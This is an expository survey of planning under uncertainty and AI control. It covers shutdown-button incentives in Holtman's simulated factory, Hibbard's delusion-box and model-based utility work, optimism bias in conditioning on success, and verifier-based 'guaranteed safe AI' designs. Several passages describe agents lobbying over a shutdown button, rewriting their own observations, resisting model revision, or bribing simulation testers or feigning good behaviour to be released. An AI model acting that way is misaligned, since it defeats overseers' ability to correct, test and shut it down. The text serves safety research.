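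In Holtman's simulated car factory, the agent lobbies people about when to press a button only if lobbying can change the date of the press and the press affects the agent's income. Petrol cars earn 2 points each until people press the button to stop their production, and lose 2 points each after that. Electric cars earn 1 point each before and after the press. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps. The agent can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press. When lobbying has no effect on the date, the agent doesn't lobby. When one lobbying action can shift the date by as little as a tenth of a step, it lobbies once and gets an extra step of petrol cars. If electric cars instead earn 2 points after the press, the button no longer affects the agent's income and the agent stops lobbying. At 2.5 points, it lobbies for an earlier press.

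This limits instrumental aims less than it might seem, because a small shift in probability matters a lot when the stakes are high. Holtman tried protecting the agent's reward function with a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to it. One step of petrol production earns 20 points, so the agent would give up a step of production to lower the probability of a change by 0.2 percentage points. Holtman expects such an agent in a richer world to put a lot of resources into defences against giant meteorites. An attacker could also extort two petrol cars from it with a threat that had just over a 0.04 percent chance of being real.

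Another attempt to remove the motive went wrong because of how it handled probability. Nate Soares and colleagues considered compensating an agent for a button press with the utility it would have expected on the condition that nobody pressed the button. In Holtman's version of their example, the agent can build a small arm that presses the button if it loses a bet. Winning doubles one step's output and losing wipes it out. If the button was not pressed, the agent must have won, so the compensation for losing equals the value of winning. The agent therefore takes the bet even with a 30 percent chance of winning, while without compensation it bets only once that chance reaches 70 percent. Asking a model for successful plans can go wrong in a similar way. Holtman's correction drops the condition, and the agent then bets only when the odds are even or better. The condition also fails if the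 agent is certain that the button will be pressed, because the compensation is then conditional on an event of probability zero and has no defined value.

### Luck and the evidence for a goal

In a deterministic world, anyone who knows the transition rule can infer from a flood that the operator took an action that leads to floods. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a good result may be luck. A saboteur who wants to flood the valley will hold back the water in every storm, but nine times out of ten the reservoir will fill and the valley will stay dry.

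An observer can still compare how probable the record is under each goal. Suppose careful operators flood the valley in 2 percent of storms by misjudging them, saboteurs flood it in 10 percent, and one operator in a hundred is a saboteur. A single flood raises the probability that this operator is a saboteur from 1 percent to about 5 percent. Three floods in ten storms raise it to about 41 percent.

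An observer who knows the odds an operator faced can learn more about the operator's objective from choices than from results. An operator who scores a partial supply at 0.8 releases water once the flood risk from holding passes 0.2. One who scores it at 0.95 releases once the risk passes 0.05, and the saboteur never does. Of the three, only the saboteur would hold at a risk of 0.3, so the observer can identify the saboteur from that choice whether or not the valley floods. Levine describes inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out from an agent's behaviour which utility function it is effectively maximising. Richens and colleagues did the reverse, using known goals and the points where an agent switched its choice to recover the probabilities.

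We still can't tell an operator's goals from their beliefs using the switching point alone when both are unknown. An operator who starts releasing at a forecast risk of 0.05 may score a partial supply at 0.95 and trust the forecast, or score it at 0.8 and believe the true risk is four times the forecast.

### Goals written as distributions

A planner in a stochastic world produces a distribution over histories, so its goal can take the same form. Let g(τ) be the probability the planner would like each history τ to have, and P_π(τ) the probability it gets under policy π. The planner then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when they are equal:

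KL(P_π ‖ g) = Σ P_π(τ) log [ P_π(τ) / g(τ) ] = −E_π[ log g(τ) ] − H(P_π).

H is the entropy, which is zero when one history is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. If u(τ) = log g(τ), the first term is minus the expected utility. Levine notes that any bounded utility on observations has this form, up to an added constant, so a distribution can express the same preferences as any such utility. The two objectives differ by the entropy term.

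Suppose the operator's goal distribution is the first column below, with each night counting as a whole history.

| Outcome | Goal | Maximising expected log g | Minimising divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supply | 0.50 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Partial supply | 0.49 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Flood | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |

The expected-utility planner scores holding at −1.08 and releasing at −0.71, so it releases every time. The divergence minimiser holds on about 49 percent of nights. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains that, in general, a planner that matches a distribution acts to make a moderately preferred outcome happen moderately often, while a utility maximiser pursues the highest-scoring outcome.

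Floods occur five times as often as the goal g specifies. No policy can match g exactly, because only holding fills the reservoir and one hold in ten ends in a flood. The entropy term counts the storm's randomness as well as the operator's, so it gives holding a bonus for its uncertain result, which is a strange thing to reward when running a dam.

A sharper goal reduces the effect. If the operator raises each probability in g to the tenth power and rescales, she holds on only about 3 percent of nights. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) recovers expected utility as the limit of this sharpening, when the target is sharp enough to outweigh the entropy. It favours distributions as the more general description because every system has one, but not every system has a utility function for which it is optimal. Having a distribution is therefore no sign that a system has a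 goal.

Versions of this objective are already in use. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) defines the goal as a distribution over final states only and adds the running costs of getting there. Developers of language models commonly maximise a reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the original model p₀. As *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) shows, this is the same as minimising the divergence from

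p*(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp(β r(τ)) / Z,

where τ is a text, β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The target is the original model's distribution with more weight on the texts that score well.

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, adds a term for learning. In Levine's account, an agent of this kind has a goal distribution g over its observations x and picks a policy that makes

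Σ E_π[ −log g(x_t) ] − Σ I_π(z_t ; x_t)

small. The second sum is the information that the agent expects each observation to carry about the hidden state z of the world. The expected-utility operator would pay nothing for a radar that could never change her decision. This agent values the reading for its own sake. Levine describes the term as a cheaper substitute for planning far enough ahead to see what the information will be good for.

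### Utility that refers to hidden variables

A weakness of goals about observations is that changing the observations may be easier than changing the world. For example, a program that scores itself by the reading on a flood gauge can score as well by disconnecting the gauge as by keeping the valley dry.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) starts from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's version of this problem, in which a delusion box lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. A reinforcement learner whose reward arrives as part of the observation can use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r its average reward when it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r is 0.9, using the box is worth more once P exceeds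 about 0.91, and the agent can raise P above that level by exploring. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent rewarded for predicting its next observation would also use the box, because the box's output is easier to predict than the world.

Hibbard's remedy has two steps. The agent first learns a stochastic model of its environment from the history h of its actions and observations. It picks the program q that best combines fit with brevity, where |q| is the program's length:

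λ(h) = the q that maximises P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|).

Utility then refers to the hidden variables in that model. Writing z for a history of their values, the agent averages over the values they might have had:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over all z.

The example is a world of three variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At every step, r copies the previous s, and v copies the previous r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, but there is a 1 percent chance that its value is reversed. The agent has two sensors, which normally show s and v, and it never sees r. It can turn on a delusion box to make the sensors show any values it chooses. Its utility is 1 when its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

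The designers write that phrase before the agent knows anything about the world, so the agent has to find what the phrase refers to. During a training period, the two sensors run through a cycle of seven patterns, too many for two true-or-false variables to produce. If the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off, the cycle usually resumes without losing its place, so something other than the sensors must store its position. Hibbard checked 1,458 candidate sets of rules by computer, and only the true rules reproduced the pattern. The model the agent learns will very probably contain a third variable, which is what the phrase refers to.

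Hibbard then proves that an agent with this model and this utility function will not use the box. In the later book, Hibbard says that an agent that keeps watching guesses r correctly 99 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for one that stays in the box, because the agent in the box can't see the random reversals as they accumulate. (The 99 percent figure looks slightly low. Since r copies the s that the agent saw one step earlier, an agent that keeps watching could always be right. A single step in the box would lower its accuracy to 99 percent, so using the box is still worse.) In a second example, the variable is visible but takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent has to predict it. Watching scores 0.875, compared with 0.5 for the box.

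The argument depends on the world being stochastic. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can work out everything that follows, so its utility gives it no reason to keep observing. In a stochastic world, it keeps observing, for the same reason that the reservoir operator wants a forecast. The agent may also seek more and better sensors, as Hibbard acknowledges, though nobody gave it that instrumental aim.

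These two examples don't prove a general result, and both score the agent for guessing correctly, which makes observation unusually valuable. A program that scores the actual water in the valley would gain nothing by disconnecting the gauge, because its model would still predict that the water was there. However, disconnecting the gauge would also lose it nothing if no reading could change its decisions.

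The more serious objection is that the specification may match nothing in the learned model. The model might have no unobserved variable, or several. The agent then fails, or keeps learning in case a match appears. Hibbard concedes that the method can't work where designers know nothing about the environment, but expects people who build agents for the physical world to know enough. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. This assumes that the learned model will contain something that corresponds to John Smith's health, which the brevity rule does not guarantee.

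Chance makes the matching less reliable. The random reversals of s might coincide with one of the agent's actions, and the agent could then learn a model in which the action causes them. More data makes this less likely but does not rule it out. When the agent revises its model, the phrase may also match a different variable, which would change the agent's objective. Hibbard warns that an agent that foresees the revision may try to prevent it, because its current utility function gives it no reason to want a new one.

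## Why asking a model for successful plans can select for luck

Instead of scoring actions one by one, a planner can use a predictor to find which actions usually come before a good result, and then take those. This method, planning by conditioning, is popular because it turns planning into ordinary prediction. Decision Transformer, a well-known system from 2021, uses a sequence model trained on records of states, actions and rewards. The user specifies a desired return (the total reward over an episode), and the system takes the actions that the model predicts would accompany it. When results depend on chance, this method can favour actions that worked only through luck.

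### What the question computes

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an action among the recorded successes:

P(a | success) = P(success | a) · P(a) / P(success).

The factor P(a) is how often the action appears in the data. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) gives the same formula for longer tasks. There, P(success | a) is the chance of eventual success if the agent takes action a now and then behaves as the people in the records did.

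Suppose action A succeeds 90 percent of the time but is rare in the data, while B is common and succeeds half the time.

| Action | Share of the data | Success rate | Share of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 0.09 / 0.54 = 17% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 0.45 / 0.54 = 83% |

A planner that draws its actions from the last column picks B with probability 0.83 and succeeds about 57 percent of the time, slightly better than the 54 percent in the records. If it always takes the most probable action, it picks B every time and succeeds 50 percent of the time, which is worse than the records. A planner that compares P(success | do(a)) picks A and succeeds 90 percent of the time, assuming that no hidden factor influenced both the recorded choices and the results. This comparison rightly leaves out P(a), because how often people chose an action doesn't affect whether it works.

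In the reservoir example, the failure is worse. Suppose the operator asks which action usually comes before a full supply. Only holding the water produces one, so P(hold | full supply) = 1. This calculation includes only the nights when holding turned out well, so the probability of a flood cancels out. If that probability rose from 0.1 to 0.99, the answer would still be to hold, even though the expected utility of holding would be 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−500) = −494.

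She could ask for "no flood" instead. If earlier operators held on half of such nights, they held on 0.45 / 0.95, or 47 percent, of the nights without a flood. The planner would then hold almost half the time, even though it should always release when there is a village in the valley.

### Where the fault disappears

If the world is deterministic and the model sees everything relevant, a sequence of actions that worked once will work again, so there is no luck to select for. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves a more general condition. With unlimited data, a conditioned policy reliably reaches a goal exactly when learning that the goal was reached would not change the probabilities of the states that follow from given actions. A deterministic world meets this condition because each of those probabilities is already 0 or 1. The goal of a full supply does not meet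 it, because learning that the reservoir filled changes the probability of a flood after holding from 0.1 to 0.

Writing text is deterministic in this sense, since each new token is added to the text so far. Developers often train language models on their own answers that a checker marked correct. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that in a deterministic setting, imitating successful runs also reproduces the states those runs passed through. In a stochastic setting it doesn't, because the imitator copies the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". A conversation is stochastic for the model because the model doesn't choose the other person's replies.

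Fixed rules alone don't prevent this problem, either. The driver of the car ahead may already have decided whether to brake, but a model that can't observe that decision has to treat the braking as random.

Paster and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks hid the problem. Developers had mostly tested these systems on simulated walking robots and Atari games, where chance plays little or no part.

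### Searching over whole histories

A related method has the model generate complete histories, with actions and results together, and keeps the ones with the highest return. Trajectory Transformer, also from 2021, does this with beam search, which extends several partial histories at a time and discards the less promising ones. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with an example. One action leads to a reward of 10 or −10, and the other to 6 or 4, each with equal probability. The second action is better on average, with a mean reward of 5 rather than 0, but the search finds the history that ends in 10, so the planner takes the first. The search has selected a favourable result along with the action, although the planner controls only the action. Villaflor and colleagues call this optimism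 bias. Decision Transformer has the same problem when the user asks for the highest return in the data.

The same error appears in control as inference, which treats planning as a problem of updating probabilities. In the version that Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes, each step t has an extra variable that is either "optimal" or not, and its probability of being optimal is proportional to exp(r_t), where r_t is the reward at that step. Conditioning on every step being optimal gives

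P(τ | all steps optimal) ∝ P(τ) · exp(Σ r_t).

In a deterministic world, the most probable history is then the one with the highest reward. In a stochastic world, the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp V(s′) ],

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. The exponential lets one very good result outweigh many bad ones. With the operator's original utilities as rewards, holding is worth log(0.9 · e¹⁰⁰ + 0.1 · e⁻⁵⁰⁰), which is about 99.9, and releasing is worth 70. Holding stays ahead until the probability of a full supply falls below e⁻³⁰, about one in ten trillion.

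The choice also depends on the unit of utility, which doesn't affect an expected-utility planner's choice. If the operator rescales the same scores to run from 0 to 1, holding is worth about 0.93 and releasing 0.95, so releasing ranks higher.

According to Sergey Levine, the problem arises because this calculation lets the agent alter the world's dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. The penalty for removing the flood is small, because doing so shifts a probability of only 0.1. His remedy is to fix the transition probabilities at their true values and adjust only the policy. The second term then becomes the plain average E[V(s′)], holding scores 40 again, and the planner almost always releases. The new objective is expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, so it rewards some randomness in the operator's choices but not in the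 storm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise treats the optimism as an artifact of exact inference.

### Two remedies from 2022

Paster and colleagues tested conditioning on three tasks that involve chance. In the first, one action always gives a reward of 1, and two others are gambles that lose on average. One gamble gives a reward of 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the recorded episodes with a reward of exactly 1, a third came from this gamble, so a policy that imitates those episodes averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17. More data wouldn't help, because this policy already imitates those episodes exactly.

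The second task was Connect Four against an opponent who failed to play in the rightmost column 20 percent of the time. Some of the training games came from a player who always played in that column and could win only when the opponent failed to block it. The third task was a simplified version of the tile game 2048, with a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The comparison included conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the average return of each action and deliberately lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data. The best possible average on every task is 1.

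| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for Decision Transformer is doubtful because, according to the paper's text, the return-conditioned agent never averaged more than 0.2. On 2048, training the agent on all five million frames instead of 5 percent of them did not improve its results.

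ESPER, the paper's own method, first sorts the recorded episodes into clusters, using two competing training signals. A cluster label should help predict the agent's actions, but it should not help a separate dynamics model predict the next state. A label that recorded good luck would help the dynamics model, so training removes that information. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with its cluster's average and trains a policy conditioned on those averages. In the reservoir example, the nights of holding would form one cluster with an average of 40, and the nights of releasing another with an average of 70. The policy then releases the water when a user requests 70, and the user can't request 100 because no cluster averages that much.

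*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) uses a similar idea. Its policy conditions on a learned code, and training penalises any information in the code about rewards or next states beyond what the history and current action provide.

Villaflor and colleagues instead trained two separate models, one for the agent's behaviour and one for the world. Their system, SPLT Transformer, uses up to 16 codes for possible behaviours and 16 for possible responses from the world. It predicts the return R_ij for every pairing of behaviour i with response j, at most 256 in all, and picks the behaviour with the best worst case:

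max over i of min over j of R_ij.

It carries out the first action and then plans again.

The first test of SPLT used a simple driving simulation. A car follows another, which brakes hard half the time and speeds away the other half. The following car earns reward for distance and loses 100 points in a crash. Decision Transformer, conditioned on the highest return in the data, crashed every time the leading car braked, and averaged 28.5. With a target return tuned by hand, it never crashed and averaged 73.4. SPLT also never crashed and averaged 78.5, close to the 78.6 of the best controller used to generate the data. Trajectory Transformer averaged 58.8 with its default search. With a more aggressive search, it averaged 67.3 but crashed in about 8 percent of trials.

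The advantage was smaller in more realistic driving. On routes through an unfamiliar simulated town, SPLT succeeded 96.3 percent of the time, compared with 96.0 for the hand-tuned Decision Transformer, 95.3 for plain imitation and 89.0 for Trajectory Transformer. Implicit Q-learning, which learns the values of actions from the data and has no world model, did better than all of them at 99.0 percent. On a harder driving benchmark, SPLT scored 68.5 and the hand-tuned Decision Transformer 70.4, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The simple simulation is good evidence that the bias exists. The realistic tests are weaker evidence of how much it harms performance, since tuning the target return removed most of the gap. But Villaflor and colleagues note that this tuning requires trial runs or prior knowledge of the test conditions.

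Planning for the worst case also departs from the expected-utility rule. With only a few sheds below the dam, that rule favours holding the water. A worst-case planner compares −50 with 70 and releases it, however unlikely the flood is.

### What later work changed

Conditioning on success is safer than these failures suggest, provided that "success" means the outcome the planner is meant to achieve. Russo proved in 2026 that if success is a yes-or-no result and the planner samples exactly from P(a | success), its success rate never falls below the rate in the data. For a single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of the success rates across actions, divided by the square of their average. With actions A and B, that is 0.0144 / 0.54², or 4.9 percent, which accounts for the rise from 54 to about 57 percent. Under these conditions, the method fails by improving the success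 rate too little. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505 and appear equally often in the data. Conditioning raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, one percent of the possible gain.

The theorem doesn't help the operator who asked for a full supply. Her planner makes a full supply more likely, but it ignores floods because her definition of success left them out. Russo turns graded results into a faithful yes-or-no label by rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, then marking each episode a success with a probability equal to its score. In the village example, a full supply always counts as a success, a partial supply counts 95 percent of the time, and a flood never does. Holding then succeeds with probability 0.9 and releasing with probability 0.95. If the two are equally common in the data, the planner releases 51 percent of the time, a very small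 improvement on the 50 percent in the data.

A common shortcut is to count every return above some threshold as a success. Russo examines a case with 100 actions. One has returns concentrated around 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 and often land near 0 or 1. A fairly high threshold works better than the faithful label. With a threshold of 0.8, the good action succeeds about 92 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for a typical one of the others. With a threshold of 0.99, the good action succeeds only 1.5 percent of the time and the typical one about 6 percent, so conditioning on success favours the volatile actions.

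Learning from failures as well as successes can help correct for how common an action is. In the earlier example, A makes up 17 percent of the successes but only 2 percent of the failures, which shows that it is the better action even though it is rare. Sarangi and Sinha study a training method that imitates successes and also pushes the probabilities of successful actions above those of failed ones. They prove that, for single decisions, this does at least as well as conditioning on success alone if both parts of the training objective are strong enough. The result does not extend to longer tasks, and they construct one where conditioning on success alone does better whatever the settings.

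Conditioning on success can also make a model too cautious. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and starting with a diamond but choosing a heart later always loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually choose a heart later. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart. A model conditioned on winning also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, as if someone less competent would make its later moves, even though it would complete the sequence after starting with a diamond.

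Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions and their results leads in the limit to an optimal policy. In the example with A and B, each round multiplies the odds of A by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, so after eight rounds the planner picks A about 92 percent of the time. This is a problem for anyone who wants a predictor without goals, because if the model acts in the real world between rounds, the effects of its outputs shape its training, which consequence-invariant training rules out.

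Some proposed fixes don't remove the original fault. *Planning with Sequence Models through Iterative Energy Minimization* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that repeatedly revises a whole plan until the model rates its actions as highly probable. Chen and colleagues argue that this avoids the problem of luck if successful actions dominate the data. In two mazes where turns failed 20 percent of the time, their planner succeeded in 57.5 and 33.3 percent of attempts, compared with 30.8 and 28.3 percent for Decision Transformer. But the planner still selects actions that are common in the data. It would choose B over A even if the model were trained only on successes, because B accounts for 83 percent of them.

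Standard return conditioning also has a limit unrelated to luck. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) shows that it can fail to join the good beginning of one recorded episode to the good ending of another, in which case it does no better than the best single episode in the data.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A sequence model can also make false predictions when it acts step by step. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model itself has to choose, with no information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then treats that choice as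 if the expert had made it and predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

The effect can build up over time. Suppose the reservoir's gates need a decision every hour, and a model that can't observe the weather imitates the earlier operators, who held the water four times as often on mild nights as on severe ones. The model starts with a 10 percent probability of a severe storm. After it samples "hold" and adds this to its record, that probability falls to 2.7 percent. A second "hold" lowers it to 0.7 percent, even though the model has received no information about the weather.

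The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, such as where the prize is or how severe the storm is, and let o be what the model observes after acting. The two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a),

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The second leaves out P(a | θ), the evidence that an informed person's choice would have provided. The model can then learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them, so the probability of a severe storm stays at 10 percent until the model observes something relevant.

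Ortega and colleagues compared the two rules on a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays off 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The model imitates an expert who picks the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Under the first rule, picking an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A loss multiplies them by only 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, so the odds double each time the model pulls an arm and loses. In two of the three runs shown, the model settled on a wrong arm. Under the second rule, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains how the model can settle on a wrong arm under the first rule.

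Similarly, Douglas and colleagues describe a language model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper, then treats its guess as evidence and repeats the name with more confidence. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the model's observations already reveal most of what the expert knew.

### What the remedies need

Calculating the effect of an intervention requires knowing which variables influence which. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the model would be right to expect the prize in the box it opened. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the model acts and an expert who can see the hidden fact shows what she would have done at that point. Recordings alone are not enough for this method, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Ortega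 and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. The retraining that Douglas and colleagues propose doesn't need an expert, but it needs real or simulated results for the model's own actions.

Most of the remedies for luck depend on a good dynamics model. ESPER removes luck from its cluster labels only to the extent that its dynamics model can detect it, and Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail where a reasonably strong model can't be learned. SPLT guards against bad outcomes only if its world model generates them. If none of its 16 responses includes a flood, the worst case won't either. *STORI* (2025) describes how different kinds of chance make such models wrong. A model that leaves out random failures in carrying out actions is systematically biased, and one that lacks important state variables can become unreliable over long periods. Q-learning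 methods don't simulate the future, but they estimate average results from the data, so they still need enough examples of what usually follows each action.

Anyone with an accurate model of what follows from each action can apply the expected-utility rule directly, without conditioning on success. Conditioning is still useful for suggesting candidate actions, since those that often precede success are a sensible place to start.

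## Designs that keep the world model separate from the planner

The reservoir operator's world model covers only one valley. Some researchers want to model whole societies or sciences and use these models to keep advanced AI under control. This requires training the model without giving the learning system a motive to interfere with the world, and finding out what a planner would do with the model before it acts. The proposals differ on how much of the model people need to understand.

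### A learner that only reports

Hibbard divides the AI into a learner and an agent. The learner observes the world for a period that its designers choose. It then learns a model from the recorded history h, again by balancing fit against brevity, and outputs it. The agent later plans with that model.

The learner must not act, but it would learn little about the effects of AI actions from a history that contains none. Hibbard's solution is to use many surrogate agents, each of which talks with one person and with no other surrogate. The learner observes these conversations, as well as how people interact with one another and with physical objects. Hibbard argues that a surrogate that communicates with only one person can't build a model of society, so it can't pose the threat that an AI with such a model would.

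Hibbard argues that the learner is safe because its score for a model depends only on that model and the history h, which ended before the learner computed anything. Like a predictor trained on a fixed archive, the learner can't improve its score by giving a false report. The history may contain enough information to work out how people plan to use the model, but the learner never does so because it makes no predictions. Hibbard concludes that the learner will report its model accurately and take no unintended instrumental actions, such as seizing computers because extra computing power helps with almost any goal.

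The proof assumes that the learner finds the exact maximum. A real learner would stop short of it, and the proof doesn't cover which of the many good models it would then output. More computing power would also let the learner score higher, which could give it an incentive to seize more, although a learner that neither plans nor acts couldn't do so. Hibbard accepts the general point that real systems have to approximate, which makes proofs about them difficult.

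The surrogates are a bigger gap in the design. Hibbard describes them as safe and human-level, so the design can't start until many such AIs exist. They must also learn separately, which rules out a company training one shared model on all its users' conversations.

### Watching an agent inside the model

Hibbard's decision support system tests an agent inside the learned model. The agent picks an action, the model samples an observation from its learned probabilities, and the cycle repeats until a preset end time. Because the model is stochastic, the system runs the simulation many times to produce an ensemble of possible futures.

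People then explore the results in a viewer that combines Google Earth with Vis5D, a program Hibbard helped write for exploring weather simulations. They can zoom in on a place, move through time, compare runs side by side and calculate statistics on health or wealth. The runs are meant to show what kind of world the agent would steer towards, though Hibbard doesn't expect them to be accurate forecasts. For example, if an agent told to keep a reservoir full bought out the village below the dam in most runs, testers would see this even if they had never thought to forbid it.

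People checking a sample of runs would probably not see rare failures. If an agent's plan leads to disaster one time in a thousand, there is about a 90 percent chance that a hundred runs will include no disasters. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and someone still has to notice it.

Hibbard also worries that the agent might influence the testers. The model may contain the information that people have built a test system and that the agent is inside it. If the agent's utility function referred to the real world, the agent could use its simulated actions to influence the testers, so the designers define its utility in terms of the simulated world only. Even then, the agent could try to bribe the testers with a message in a simulated scene, offering to work for them in the real world if they alter the simulation in its favour and let it out. Hibbard's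 remedy is to finish every run before anyone looks at it. An agent that discovers the test will then also discover that the testers won't see its message until it is too late to alter the run.

The testers may be tempted even without a bribe, since they can see what a powerful agent could do for them. Hibbard recommends publishing the test results and treating this temptation as seriously as the nuclear weapons industry treats human error.

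Confining the agent's goals to the simulation is easy when its utility function is a line of code. It is much harder with a trained neural network, because nobody knows how to find the network's goals and redirect them from the real world to a simulated one. A network with goals about the real world might behave well in the simulation in order to be released. Hibbard's assurance that tested agents won't do this depends on the redirection working.

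### Putting a bound on harm

A proof can cover rare events that an ensemble would miss, as long as the model includes them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The AI that proposes the actions can remain a black box, because safety depends on the verifier's check.

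This kind of world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set represents what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which a single probability can't express. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a flood, to each combination of policy and model. The verifier calculates or bounds that number, and the policy passes if the result is in a permitted range.

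Take the reservoir operator's two hydrological models, with flood risks of 0.02 and 0.18, and suppose the evidence now favours the first by nine to one. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.036, so holding passes a 5 percent limit. A verifier that treats the two models as a set M requires

max over m in M of P_m(flood | π) ≤ 0.05.

The worst case is 0.18, so holding fails. More evidence for the optimistic model doesn't change this unless the operator drops the pessimistic model from the set. Using the worst case protects her if she trusts the optimistic model too much, but it also rules out many actions that would have been fine.

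Over several steps, the verifier has to assume the worst at each one. Let B_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within k steps of state s that the set allows. It is 1 if s is already harmful, and B_0(s) is 0 for every other state. For the rest,

B_k(s) = max over T of Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) · B_{k−1}(s′), summed over all s′,

where T ranges over the transition rules in the set. If the flood risk could lie anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18 in each storm, holding through ten storms causes at least one flood with probability between 0.18 and 0.86. To keep the total below 5 percent, the worst-case risk per storm would have to be about half of one percent.

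This calculation visits every state, which is impossible for a large system. A certificate can avoid it. Suppose a wet spell begins with the water five metres below the top of a dam. Each day the level rises by a metre with some probability that never exceeds 0.2, and otherwise it falls by a metre. The spell ends when the water returns to its normal level. Give each level the score V = 0.25^d, where d is the distance to the top in metres. The score is 1 at the top, and its expected value tomorrow is at most

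0.2 × 4V + 0.8 × V/4 = V.

A score that is never negative and never rises on average is called a supermartingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. The water therefore reaches the top with probability at most 0.25⁵, about 0.001, whatever the daily probabilities are within the allowed range. Finding a suitable score can be hard, but checking one only requires confirming the inequality. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann proposes that AI systems search for certificates like this, which are often neural networks, and that a small trusted program check them.

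Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and only levels 8 to 10 provide strong guarantees. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models on a separate scale, where a trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Hibbard's system would rank near the bottom of both scales.

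### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period, monitoring whether events still fit the model, and keeping a verified backup controller. Switching the AI off is not always safe. A self-driving car, for example, has to get off the road first.

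Writing the specification is also hard. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting definition of harm: an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Someone has to choose the default. For the reservoir operator, releasing water scores 70 and a full supply scores 100. If the default is a full supply, she harms the farmers every time she releases water she could have held safely. If the default is 60, releasing water never counts as harming them.

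People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable, and point out that such a model would amount to a general AI. They propose instead listing what a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring safety in every case. This could work for a car, because a pedestrian has only a few ways to move in the next second. It seems much less promising for a chatbot, because somebody could misuse almost any answer, so almost no answer would meet the requirement.

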